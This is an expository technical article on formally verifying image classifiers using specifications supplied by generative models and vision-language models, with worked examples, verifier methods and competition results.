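# Using generative and vision-language models to specify what neural network verification should prove

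## Why would anyone specify one neural network with another?

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some set. The proof requires both the network, which is a long but fully explicit piece of arithmetic, and an equally explicit definition of "correctly". For networks that process images, the definition is often harder to get, because nobody has a formula for things like a pedestrian in fog. Some researchers therefore use a second trained network to supply the definition, such as one that generates images of foggy streets or one that scores how well the caption "a pedestrian" fits a photograph.

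A neural network might, for example, sort small photographs of traffic signs into the 43 types in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a standard public dataset. Its makers would want to prove that it recognises stop signs, including those in snow.

### Writing down what should be true

A specification is a mathematical statement of which outputs a network may give on which inputs. Almost all of them have the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this relation". Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it as

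$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the network under test (the one about which somebody wants a proof), $P$ picks out the inputs and $Q$ the acceptable outputs.

This form of specification works well when each input already has a meaning. The networks in ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, advise aircraft how to avoid a collision, and their inputs are five numbers describing distance, angles and speeds. The condition in the rule "If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, do not advise 'clear of conflict'" can be written as a few intervals on those numbers. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels, by contrast, reaches the classifier as 2,700 brightness values, and no single value represents the sign's shape.

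So for images researchers mostly settle for a different property, pixel-ball robustness. Start from one photograph $x^*$ that everyone agrees is a stop sign, pick a small number $\varepsilon$, and require that

$$\max_i |x_i - x^*_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{stop}.$$

The network's answer must stay the same when every pixel value changes by up to $\varepsilon$, in any combination. With this way of measuring distance, the "ball" is really a box. The property came from the finding that changes too small for a person to see could flip the answers of very accurate networks. A proof of pixel-ball robustness rules that out around the chosen photograph.

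A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a photograph cannot usefully specify robustness to snow. Snow on a red stop sign raises some pixel values from near 30 to near 250, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon$ would have to exceed 200. A ball that large also contains a plain grey rectangle with every value at 128, because that rectangle lies within 128 of every possible image. A ball of the same size around a photograph of a speed-limit sign contains it too, so the classifier would have to call the rectangle both a stop sign and a speed-limit sign. Enlarging the ball does not work because it grows in all directions, and snow lies in only a few of them.

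Snowy signs are hard to describe directly. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) consider a car that must slow down when a stop sign comes into view. They point out that the specification would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of all possible stop signs at the level of pixels. Anyone who could write that specification could program the detector by hand, without machine learning. Bollig (2026) makes the same point about telling dogs from cats in *Verification of Neural Networks*. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual stopgap, which is to draw a small region around each training image and treat the union of the regions as "realistic inputs". These regions cover snowy signs only to the extent that the training images include them.

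The field's benchmarks reflect the difficulty. In *Verification of neural networks*, researchers at CEA-List, a French research institute, complain that the benchmarks lean towards a very specific class of problems, far from what industrial users need.

### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove that the specification holds for every input in the specified set. It finds a proof, returns a counterexample (an input on which the specification fails), or stops without an answer, usually because time has run out. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) lists the same outcomes for Marabou, a widely used verifier.

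A test runs the network on one input and checks the result, but a proof must cover every input in a set. If each of the 2,700 values in a small photograph may stay the same or move up or down by one step, the set contains $3^{2700}$ images, a number with more than 1,200 digits. That is far too many to test individually, so a verifier analyzes the whole set at once.

A verifier can give an exact answer when the network is piecewise linear, meaning that its arithmetic consists of straight-line pieces joined at corners. The verifier translates the network and the specification into one logical formula and searches for an input that breaks the specification. If none exists, the specification holds. This search gets slow, so most tools fall back on bounds that are faster to compute. For example, suppose a network copies a single input $x$, between 0 and 1, into two neurons $a$ and $b$, and outputs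 $a - b$. The output is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only the range of each neuron puts it between −1 and 1, because $a$ and $b$ each range from 0 to 1. That range is an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every possible output and is easier to reason about.

The crude bound is too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 0.5. It allows the pair $a = 1$, $b = 0$, which is a spurious counterexample because no $x$ produces it. Splitting the input range in half and bounding each half separately lowers the bound to exactly 0.5 in both, which completes the proof. The best verifiers of 2026 do essentially this, with far more sophisticated bounds and on graphics processors.

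Over-approximation can make a verifier fail to prove something true, but it cannot make it prove something false, since whatever holds for every value in the larger set also holds for the smaller set inside it. A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true of the mathematical objects that its user supplied. In practice, soundness can fail because many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic while the deployed network rounds, and because verifiers have bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eight of the thirteen tools in that year's contest, including the winner with one, returned at least one result that the organisers scored as wrong. These results include counterexamples that tools claimed without evidence.

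The same competition shows mixed results for such tools on pixel balls. The winner proved all 18 queries on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so size alone is no longer the obstacle it was. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, classifiers trained specifically to be provable reached a certified accuracy of about 35% when every pixel could move by up to 8 steps out of 255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves the ball. Results were worst on the traffic sign benchmark, which has 45 pixel-ball queries about three classifiers whose weights or internal signals take only the values +1 and −1. No tool proved any of these queries, and the best tool found counterexamples to 36. These networks are unusual, so the results may not apply to sign classifiers in general. Even if a tool had proved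 all 45 queries, the proofs would have covered only small pixel changes to nine photographs, not the effects of snow.

### A second network that supplies the inputs

A learned specification is one whose meaning depends on the output of another trained network, called the specification oracle. The specification takes the oracle's output as true. An oracle can do two different jobs, and the first is to produce the set of images that the property covers.

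The oracle for this job is a generator, a trained network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The list is a latent code, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. Suppose a generator $G$ has learned to draw stop signs under varying amounts of snow. "Every stop sign in snow" then becomes "every image that $G$ draws from a code in this region", and the region can be as simple as a ball:

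$$\|z\| \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; f(G(z)) = \text{stop}.$$

This resembles pixel-ball robustness, except that $z$ may have only a handful of entries, compared with the photograph's 2,700, and changing $z$ changes the snow instead of a single pixel. The generator followed by the classifier forms one longer network, so a verifier can treat them as a single network.

One of the two common families of generator is the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the generator's images from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator scores as real. Users normally discard the discriminator after training, but one of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe keeps both networks. Its generator draws the view from a car, given the distance to the vehicle ahead and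 four numbers for the surroundings, and its discriminator also estimates that distance from the image. The best tools proved that the two distances agree in 8 of 21 queries and found counterexamples in 12. The counterexamples show that either the generator does not always draw the distance it is given or the discriminator sometimes misjudges it.

A surrogate camera is a generator that takes a physical state, such as this distance, as its input and replaces the camera in a proof about a vehicle.

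A variational autoencoder (VAE) provides another way to train a generator. An encoder network compresses each image into a distribution over latent codes, described by a mean and a spread, and a decoder network, which serves as the generator, learns to rebuild the image from a code drawn from that distribution. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) uses a conditional version, which receives a clean image along with the code and returns an altered copy, for example with more fog or different brightness. A competition benchmark from the same line of work pairs a generator that slants handwritten digits with a digit classifier. Six tools settled all 72 of its queries in 2026, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples, so verifiers can handle such specifications, at least for small networks.

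How useful the proof is on the road depends on how much of the real snow the generator can reproduce, and how closely. Using a generator also allows a new kind of spurious counterexample. The verifier may return a valid latent code from which the generator produces a grey smear that nobody would call a sign.

### A second network that decides what an image shows

In the other job the oracle answers a question about an image that is already there. Xie and colleagues, who call such oracles specification networks, train a second network $g$ to detect stop signs and then write the property of their car as

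$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

For the sign classifier, the right-hand side becomes $f(x) = \text{stop}$. The variable $x$ now ranges over images, and can include every possible image, while $g$ determines which ones the property covers. Xie and colleagues tested this on ten of the German sign types, using photographs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels and three hidden layers of twelve neurons in the network under test. Their verifier proved the property for every network they trained on the signs. They also use an oracle that checks whether an image resembles the training data, which keeps the verifier from returning counterexamples that no camera would record.

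Training a fresh detector for every concept is laborious, which is where vision-language models come in. A vision-language model (VLM) is a network trained on images and text together, and CLIP is the usual choice. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, called an embedding, and both kinds of vector live in the same space. Training on pictures with their captions pushes the embedding of each picture and that of its own caption towards the same direction. The fit between an image embedding $a$ and a text embedding $b$ is their cosine similarity,

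$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. To classify a photograph with CLIP one writes a caption for each candidate class ("an image of a truck") and picks the caption with the highest score.

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) does the same with concepts in place of classes. Its specifications are built from concept predicates, which are true-or-false statements about an image. For example, "wheels are more present than ears" holds when captions about wheels score higher than captions about ears. One specification requires this predicate to hold whenever a classifier outputs "truck". For the traffic signs, a specification might require "octagon" to be more present than "triangle" whenever the classifier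 outputs "stop". This is a mathematical statement because it compares two numbers that a computer can calculate from the image, and nobody has to define an octagon in pixels to write it.

### Whose idea of snow?

In either job, the proof is about snow or wheels as the oracle represents them, and nobody has verified the oracle. If a generator has learned to render snow as an even whitening of the whole picture, the proof covers evenly whitened signs but not a sign with its lower half buried. If a detector misses half-buried signs, the specification requires nothing of the classifier when one appears. Soundness does not rule out either fault, because it concerns only the two functions given to the verifier, not how well they match real streets. Nor can anyone first verify the oracle in the ordinary way, since that would take a formula for snow, and the oracle is used because there isn't one.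 Wu and colleagues call it an "obvious limitation" that the guarantee is only as good as the network in the specification, though they add that a person can look at a counterexample and see which of the two networks is at fault. Mangal and colleagues include the dependence in their definition, under which a classifier satisfies a specification only relative to a particular way of scoring concepts. Neider, one of the three who proposed specification networks in 2022, also co-wrote *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), which calls for large pretrained models like CLIP to serve as "constrained assistants rather than trusted oracles".

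## How does a verifier prove a property that contains a second network?

Because a generator followed by a classifier is one longer network, the property "for every latent code $z$ in the box $Z$, the classifier is right about the image $G(z)$" has the usual form,

$$\forall z:\; z \in Z \Rightarrow f(G(z)) \text{ is correct},$$

with the codes as inputs and the composed network $f \circ G$ (first $G$, then $f$) in place of a single network. The user saves the layers of both networks in one file and gives the verifier a range for each entry of $z$. The verifier itself needs no change, as long as it supports every kind of layer in $G$.

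### Keeping the two networks connected

It might seem simpler to work in two steps: find out which images $G$ can draw, then check $f$ on those. But a description of the images that is simple enough to compute with usually loses the connections between pixels. Take a code with one entry and an "image" of two pixels,

$$G(z) = (1+z,\; 1-z), \qquad -0.5 \le z \le 0.5,$$

and a classifier that is right whenever $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ is positive. Each pixel ranges from 0.5 to 1.5. A box around the outputs of $G$ therefore contains the image $(0.5,\, 0.5)$, whose score is −0.5, and the verifier proves nothing. Yet $G$ never draws that image. The first pixel is 0.5 only when $z = -0.5$, and then the second is 1.5.

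Analysing both networks together avoids this. The verifier writes each pixel as an expression in $z$ and substitutes it into the score:

$$(1+z) + (1-z) - 1.5 = 0.5.$$

The $z$ cancels, so the score is exactly 0.5 for every code, which proves the property.

Most real networks also contain ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input can have either sign, no single linear expression describes the output, so verifiers bound it between two straight lines. For an input $x$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, for example, the output is at least 0 and at most $u(x-l)/(u-l)$. Verifiers substitute these bounds backwards, layer by layer, until only $z$ is left. This gives a linear bound on the score, whose minimum over a box is easy to find. The best tools combine this method with splitting.

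Putting a generator in front makes the network longer, but it can make the query easier, because splitting often takes less computation on codes than on pixels. In the example, even the crude box method succeeds once the range of $z$ is split into quarters, because the score in each quarter is then at least 0.25. Halving the range of every entry in an eight-number code gives 256 pieces, while doing the same for a photograph with 2,700 values gives $2^{2700}$.

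### Two networks side by side

In the stop-sign property from the previous section, the detector $g$ does not feed the car's controller $f$. Both receive the same image. Xie and colleagues designed a small language for properties of this kind, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NESAL). A NESAL property looks like this:

$$\{\varphi_{pre}\}\;\; y_1 \leftarrow h_1(x_1) \wedge \dots \wedge y_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell(x_\ell) \;\;\{\varphi_{post}\}$$

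The middle part runs the networks and stores their outputs. One of the $h_i$ is the network under test and the others are specification networks, and a network may appear more than once. The precondition $\varphi_{pre}$ restricts the inputs, and the postcondition $\varphi_{post}$ states what must then hold of inputs and outputs. Both consist of arithmetic comparisons joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". The stop-sign property becomes

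$$\{x_1 = x_2\}\;\; y_1 \leftarrow f(x_1) \wedge y_2 \leftarrow g(x_2) \;\;\{y_2 = \text{yes} \rightarrow y_1 = \text{decelerate}\}.$$

To check it, the translation gives each neuron $v$ a variable $X_v$ for its output and writes down how that output depends on the previous layer. For a ReLU neuron with weights $w_{uv}$ this is

$$Y_v = \sum_u w_{uv} X_u, \qquad (Y_v \le 0 \rightarrow X_v = 0) \wedge (Y_v > 0 \rightarrow X_v = Y_v).$$

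Joining these formulas for all neurons of $f$ gives a formula $\varphi_f$ that holds exactly when the variables follow the network's computation, and likewise $\varphi_g$ for the detector. The verifier then searches for values that satisfy

$$\varphi_{pre} \wedge \varphi_f \wedge \varphi_g \wedge \neg\varphi_{post},$$

which here means an image that $g$ labels a stop sign and for which $f$ does not output "decelerate". If no such values exist, the property holds. (The paper's formal theorem has this the wrong way round, but its background section has it right.) If they do exist, the input variables spell out the counterexample. The formula only compares $f$ with $g$, so if both make the same error on the same image, there is no disagreement to find. For that reason Xie and colleagues advise training $g$ on different data from $f$ and preferably with a different architecture.

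They built their verifier by extending Marabou to accept several networks at once, which required no substantial change to its core. They then ran 2,200 tasks on a laptop, using the traffic signs and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The tasks covered three properties:

- If a detector for one class outputs "yes", the classifier must output that class.
- The classifier must be confident about any image that resembles the training data. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, decides which images do: it reproduces familiar images well and others badly.
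- Two networks with different architectures must compute nearly the same outputs.

The networks had between 10 and 105 hidden neurons. Verification produced only 50 proofs, all for the detector property on traffic signs. One task ran past the 30-minute limit, and the rest produced counterexamples. The networks had not been trained to satisfy any of these properties, so the failures are less serious than they may seem.

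Xie and colleagues attribute the 50 proofs to the low resolution of the sign images. But the sign detectors had only 15 hidden neurons, and a property of the form "if the detector outputs yes, then..." also holds if the detector never outputs yes. A user can rule this out with a second query that searches for an image on which the detector outputs yes.

When Xie and colleagues checked the confidence property on digits without the autoencoder, the counterexamples were often random noise, and they could not find one close to the original data. Adding the autoencoder gave them images that a developer could learn from.

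### Following a line through a generator

Verifying a classifier that takes its input from a generator raises a problem that a detector running alongside the classifier does not. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) encodes a photograph of a face and its mirror image, then considers the straight line between the two latent codes. Along that line, a good generator produces images of the head turning from one side to the other. The paper aims to prove that a network that detects attributes such as "bald" gives the same answer for every image along the line.

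Most fast verifiers enclose the possible images in a convex set, which contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Any convex set that contains both end images therefore also contains their pixel-by-pixel average, which looks like two half-transparent faces laid over each other. The verifier would have to prove that the detector is right about this average, even though the generator never produces it. The two-pixel example did not have this problem because its images lay on a straight line.

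When the codes lie on a line, an exact answer is possible. ExactLine, which Sotoudeh and Thakur published in 2019, follows the line through the network. A linear layer keeps a straight segment straight. A ReLU layer can bend it, but only where some neuron's input crosses zero, so the method cuts the segment at those points and follows each piece through the remaining layers. The result is a chain of segments that contains exactly the possible outputs. The number of segments stays manageable for classifiers but can grow too large for generators, and Mirman and colleagues note that better generators tend to produce more of them.

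Their own method, ApproxLine, gives up some of the exactness by replacing runs of short neighbouring segments with a box that contains them. It leaves the long segments as they are. In their worked example, a ReLU layer outputs a chain of six segments. ApproxLine puts the five short ones, which together represent 60% of the original line of codes, into one box and keeps the sixth, which represents the other 40%. If the classifier is right everywhere in the box but wrong somewhere on the sixth segment, the property fails for the line as a whole but holds for at least 60% of it.

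ApproxLine can therefore give a deterministic guarantee (the property holds for every code on the line) or a probabilistic one, which bounds the chance that it holds for a code picked at random from the line:

$$e + \sum_{j \in \text{boxes wholly right}} \lambda_j \;\le\; \Pr[\text{right}] \;\le\; e + \sum_{j \in \text{boxes at least partly right}} \lambda_j .$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the share of the line that box $j$ represents, and $e$ is the share that lies on exact segments and is right. Only the choice of code is random. The bounds are certain, unlike bounds from sampling, which hold only with some confidence, such as 99.99%.

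Mirman and colleagues tested this on 64 by 64 pixel photographs of celebrities. The generator had about 74,000 neurons, and the detector, which covers 40 attributes, had about 25,000. For 100 pairs of faces with matching attributes, ApproxLine bounded the average share of the line on which the detector was correct to within 0.002, in under 30 seconds. A convex method was faster but proved nothing. The exact method often ran out of memory, and sampling often ran out of time. On images of digits, the exact method had enough memory but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine, and two convex methods that were more precise than the first still proved nothing.

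For one turning head, ApproxLine proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same along the whole line. For another face, whose code moved in the direction that adds a moustache, it proved that 30 attributes stayed the same. "No beard" was not one of them, and the detector's answer for that attribute was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line.

These bounds are very tight, but they cover only a line in a latent space of 32 or 64 dimensions. The proof therefore applies to a single path from one pose to the other, and not to a path right next to it.

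### Refining the sigmoids

ExactLine and ApproxLine cut segments at the corners of piecewise-linear functions. Many image generators instead end in a smooth S-shaped function that keeps pixel values in range, such as the sigmoid

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. There is one sigmoid for every pixel value, so 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph. A verifier can split a ReLU into two cases that are each exactly linear, but no finite number of splits makes a sigmoid linear. Earlier tools enclosed it between two lines once, and if the resulting bound was too loose they could get no further.

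Wu and colleagues improve the enclosure only where a failed proof shows that it matters. This is an old idea from software verification, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and keep the rest of the composed network exact.
2. Ask Marabou for a proof. If it finds one, the property also holds for the real network.
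3. If Marabou returns a counterexample instead, compare the output it assigns to each sigmoid with the correct value. If they all match, the counterexample is real and the property is false.
4. If some do not match, the counterexample is spurious. For sigmoids with a wrong value, add a bound made of two line pieces that meet on the curve and cut the wrong value off. Then go back to step 2.

Suppose the input of some sigmoid ranges from −4 to 4, and the first enclosure allows any output between 0.09 and 0.91 when the input is 0. Marabou returns a counterexample that uses 0.3, although $\rho(0)$ is 0.5. The algorithm can then require the output to be at least

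$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.25\,x & \text{if } x \le 0,\\ 0.5 + 0.12\,x & \text{if } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

This bent line touches the sigmoid at 0 and lies below it everywhere else in the range, so it rules out 0.3 without ruling out any correct value. Wu and colleagues prove that two pieces are always enough to remove a given wrong value. They add at most 30 such bounds in the first round and double that limit in each later round.

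They trained conditional generators like those in the previous section, with eight-number codes (the next section explains how such a generator learns a distortion). The certified radius of an image is the largest $\delta$ for which the verifier proves that the label stays the same for all codes within $\delta$ of the average distortion, measured in standard deviations of the codes. For each of the first 100 correctly classified images, they raised $\delta$ in steps of 0.02 and allowed 20 minutes per attempt. The table gives the mean radius for four of their ten combinations of networks.

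| Distortion and networks | Fixed lines only | Fixed lines, splitting the ReLUs | Refined sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, slant: smaller generator, smallest classifier | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| MNIST, slant: larger generator, largest classifier | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| CIFAR-10, fog: first generator, first classifier | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| CIFAR-10, fog: second generator, second classifier | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 |

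Refinement helped in all ten combinations, but only by about 5 to 13%, and splitting the ReLUs had already brought a larger gain. It also took longer. In the first row, the average time for the largest proven radius rose from 8 to 84 seconds. Still, waiting for counterexamples before refining seems to be the right strategy. When Wu and colleagues gave every sigmoid finer bounds from the start, the radius in the first row was 0.137, slightly smaller than with no refinement.

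The radii are small, so the proofs cover distortions close to the average one and leave out most of the codes the generator might receive. If an entry of the code follows a bell curve, it lands within 0.157 standard deviations of its mean about one time in eight, and a proof covers the code only when all eight entries do so at once.

How large a radius the verifier can certify depends heavily on the type of distortion. With refinement and a radius of 0.1, it certified 99 of 100 digits against changes in brightness and 76 against slanting. At 0.5, it certified 89 for brightness but none for slanting. For fog on CIFAR-10, the count fell from 84 to 11. An image can go uncertified because a counterexample exists or because the verifier ran out of time.

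Another comparison shows that a proof can reveal differences between networks with nearly the same test accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained the same digit classifier in several ways, measured its accuracy on slanted digits, and then tried to prove that slanting an image could not make the classifier label it as a particular wrong digit. Two of the training methods gave accuracies of 78.7% and 79.5%, but at a radius of 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of the images for one and 73.8% for the other. Training that took the distortion into account did best on both measures, with 96.5% accuracy and 86.6% of images certified.

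All of these networks were tiny. The MNIST generators had a single hidden layer of 200 or 400 neurons, and the classifiers had at most 192 hidden neurons.

### What verifiers can handle now

General-purpose tools have since caught up with these specialized methods. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least three tools settled every query in each of three benchmarks that have a generator inside the network.

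| What the generator draws | What follows it | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View from a car | Discriminator that estimates distance | 0.5 to 68 million | 9 | 12 |
| View from a taxiing aircraft | Steering controller | 0.2 million | 59 | 1 |
| Slanted digits | Digit classifier | 0.3 to 0.9 million | 65 | 7 |

The slanted-digit networks also contain sigmoids. In 2025 a tool had at most five minutes per query on average, and three tools that did not use the refinement algorithm settled all 72 queries. The 2026 results in the previous section are similar. The counts of proofs and counterexamples may differ from year to year because benchmarks are supposed to generate their queries from a random seed, according to the competition's website, VNN-COMP.

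A figure like 68 million parameters says less about scale than one might think. The car benchmark has only five inputs, each query confines them to small ranges, and the images measure at most 64 by 64 pixels. Similarly, some of the queries about the classifier with 138 million parameters change a single pixel. In the other direction, Kaulen and colleagues include two small vision transformers, a type of network with more complicated arithmetic, that have fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The best tool proved 125 of 200 queries about them, with every pixel allowed to move by one step out of 255. (The proposers had removed the easiest queries beforehand.)

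Another benchmark separates difficulty from size more directly, by rewriting a network into one that computes exactly the same function but has more ReLUs whose input can take either sign. The best tool settled 171 of these 220 queries. A query's difficulty therefore depends largely on how many ReLUs can switch within the specified range, and a wider range of codes lets more of them switch.

Some reported proofs are also wrong. For one 2025 benchmark, the proposers built all 50 queries to have a counterexample that the usual searches miss. The published results still list 12 proofs from the tool that came second overall and 18 from the tool that came fourth. A proof is more reliable when several independent tools agree on it, as they did on the three generator benchmarks.

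For snow on traffic signs, this means a verifier could probably handle a generator if the images are small, the code has only a handful of entries, and each entry varies over a narrow range. To cover everything from a dusting to a blizzard, the user would have to divide the codes into many such regions and prove the property for each one. With ten ranges per entry, that takes 100 proofs for a code with two entries and 100 million for a code with eight.

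## How does a generative model define the inputs a property covers?

A verifier will accept any region of latent codes, so the user has to decide which region stands for "stop signs in snow". Researchers have proposed all codes weighted by their probability, a ball around the code of one photograph, a straight line segment, or a range of values for a few chosen entries of the code.

### Every image the generator draws

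Pixel-ball robustness concerns one photograph at a time. In *Verification of Neural Networks: Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) replace the finite list of test photographs with everything a generator can draw. They train one generator $G_c$ for each class $c$, so they know in advance what each image should show, and draw codes at random from a bell curve. A classifier $f$ is globally correct if, for every class,

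$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal N(0,I)}\big[f(G_c(z)) = c\big] \ge 1-p.$$

Global robustness also requires the right answer for all nearby codes:

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\,\forall z':\ \|z'-z\| \le \delta \Rightarrow f(G_c(z')) = c\,\big] \ge 1-p.$$

The definitions allow a share $p$ of failures because generators sometimes produce bad images. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, and four were "rubbish" or misidentified. A property that required the right answer for every code would therefore fail for any sensible classifier.

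Global correctness is easy to estimate because 10,000 random codes give the probability to within about one percentage point. Estimating global robustness requires a separate proof for the ball around each sampled code. At one minute per proof, 10,000 proofs take a week, and the result is still a statistical estimate. Fijalkow and Gupta judged this infeasible for the verifiers of 2019, so they searched for counterexamples instead. Within a minute they could find two nearby codes whose images the classifier labelled differently.

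Eight digit classifiers all scored above 99% on the usual test set. Their global correctness was between 97.8% and 99.6% when measured with generators trained on ordinary digits, but only between 92.8% and 97.7% with generators also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits.

Fijalkow and Gupta trained two generators in the same way on separate halves of a larger digit collection, got nearly the same results from both, and concluded that the results depend little on the choice of generator. But that comparison only changes which digits the generator saw. Changing the variety of digits moved the scores by up to six points, and a user who cares about snow has to worry about variety.

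### A ball of codes around one photograph

Often the user wants something narrower, such as every snowy version of this particular photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such a set from pairs $(x, \tilde x)$ of a clean image and an altered copy. Their set is

$$S(x) = \{\,G(x,\; \mu(x) + u\,\sigma(x)) \;:\; \|u\|_2 \le \delta\,\}.$$

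Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the codes that describe alterations of $x$, so $\delta$ is a number of standard deviations. The previous section's verification experiments with slanted digits and foggy photographs used sets of this form.

The generator is the decoder of a conditional VAE. During training, the encoder sees both images and outputs a bell curve $q$ over codes, while an additional "prior" network sees only the clean image and outputs another bell curve, with mean $\mu(x)$ and spread $\sigma(x)$. Training maximises

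$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\big[\log p(\tilde x \mid z, x)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior}).$$

The first term is large when the image rebuilt from a code drawn from $q$ is close to $\tilde x$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two bell curves coincide and grows as they separate. Without this penalty, the encoder could put the codes for snow anywhere, and a ball around $\mu(x)$ might not contain them.

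Wong and Kolter prove that training of this kind leads to two conditions:

- **Necessary subset:** $S(x)$ contains an image within a stated distance of the real altered image $\tilde x$.
- **Sufficient likelihood:** codes drawn at random from the ball give $\tilde x$ at least a stated likelihood on average.

Both theorems assume that training has already brought the two terms of the objective to certain thresholds: the first term is at least $R$, and the divergence for the $i$-th entry of the code is at most $K_i/2$. For an image with $m$ pixel values, the first threshold means that the average squared error of the rebuilt image is at most $L = -2R - m\log(2\pi)$. Now let $r$ be the radius within which a random code from a standard bell curve falls with probability $1-\alpha$. The first theorem guarantees that the ball of radius $\delta$ contains a code whose image has squared error at most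 $\eta$, where

$$\delta = Br + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}, \qquad \eta = \frac{L}{1-\alpha}.$$

The proof is by contradiction. If every code within $r$ of the encoder's mean gave an error above $L/(1-\alpha)$, those codes, which have probability $1-\alpha$, would alone push the average error above $L$, contradicting the assumption. So at least one of them gives an error of at most $L/(1-\alpha)$. The formula for $\delta$ converts the distance from the encoder's mean into a distance from $\mu(x)$. In it, $B$ bounds how much wider the encoder's bell curve can be than the prior's, and the square root bounds the gap between their means. The second theorem bounds the average error over random codes in the ball by $\eta$ times a factor that grows exponentially with the $K_i$ and $r$.

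Wu and colleagues cite these theorems as evidence that their specifications capture real distortions, but the theorems give little support at the radii the team could verify. For slanted digits, with eight-number codes, the mean radius was 0.157. Even if every entry may vary by that much, the codes stay within 0.45 of the centre. In the best case, with every $K_i$ at zero, $\delta$ equals $r$, and a random code lands that close to the centre about four times in a million. The guaranteed error $\eta$ is then more than 250,000 times $L$. The verified set may still contain realistic slants, but the theorem does not show that it does.

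The theorems also don't guarantee that the set excludes unwanted images. Wong and Kolter note that a function can be tiny on average and still be arbitrarily large at some points. They trained a generator on twelve severe corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs, including snow, frost, fog and several kinds of blur. The closest match to a real corrupted photograph had a mean squared error of about 0.005, while a random image from the set had 0.029 and the worst they could find had 0.17. A large maximum is not necessarily a fault, because a heavily blurred photograph should differ a lot from a snowy one.

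The chosen radius was 28, the largest distance from the centre to the code of any altered image in a held-out set. Half of the codes lay within 3.9 of the centre and three quarters within 10.2. A radius of 5 contained all the motion blur and JPEG compression but left out snow, frost and fog.

Wong and Kolter's own certificates come from randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the code many times and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. The size of the majority determines a radius within which the vote cannot change. Each certificate applies to the voting classifier, not the original one, and has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. With the heaviest noise they tried, Wong and Kolter certified 39.4% of test images at radius 3.9 and none at 10.2. The certificates are therefore of some use for blur but almost none for snow. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses smoothing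 in a generator's latent space to compare ordinary classifiers with ones that predict concepts first.

### A segment for a named change

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, shrink the set to a line. Their framework, GCERT, gives each named change, such as rotating a digit or closing a person's eyes, its own direction $\hat s$ in latent space. The input set is

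$$S(x) = \{\,G(z + t\,\hat s) \;:\; 0 \le t \le \delta_{\max}\,\}, \qquad G(z) = x.$$

GCERT works as follows:

1. Train a generator on images that show the change, for example digits at various angles.
2. Regulate the generator by training it further with an extra penalty, so that its images change gradually along straight lines. Each training step picks two random codes $z_0$ and $z_1$ and a point $z_\lambda = z_0 + \lambda(z_1 - z_0)$ between them, and penalises
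$$\big\|\,G(z_\lambda) - \lambda G(z_1) - (1-\lambda)G(z_0)\,\big\|.$$
(The printed formula has a sign error, but the explanation around it makes the intention clear.)
3. Compute how each pixel responds to small movements of the code, and extract perpendicular directions that each change the image in a different way. To alter only the eyes, keep the part of a direction that leaves the other pixels alone.
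4. Find the code $z$ of the photograph and draw the segment from $z$ to $z + \delta_{\max}\hat s$.
5. Give a verifier the segment and the composed network $f \circ G$.

The penalty in step 2 is an odd choice for transformations such as rotation. If it reached zero, the image halfway between the two endpoints would be their pixel average, which shows two overlapping digits instead of one digit at half the angle. The generator's original training objective, which still applies, has to prevent this.

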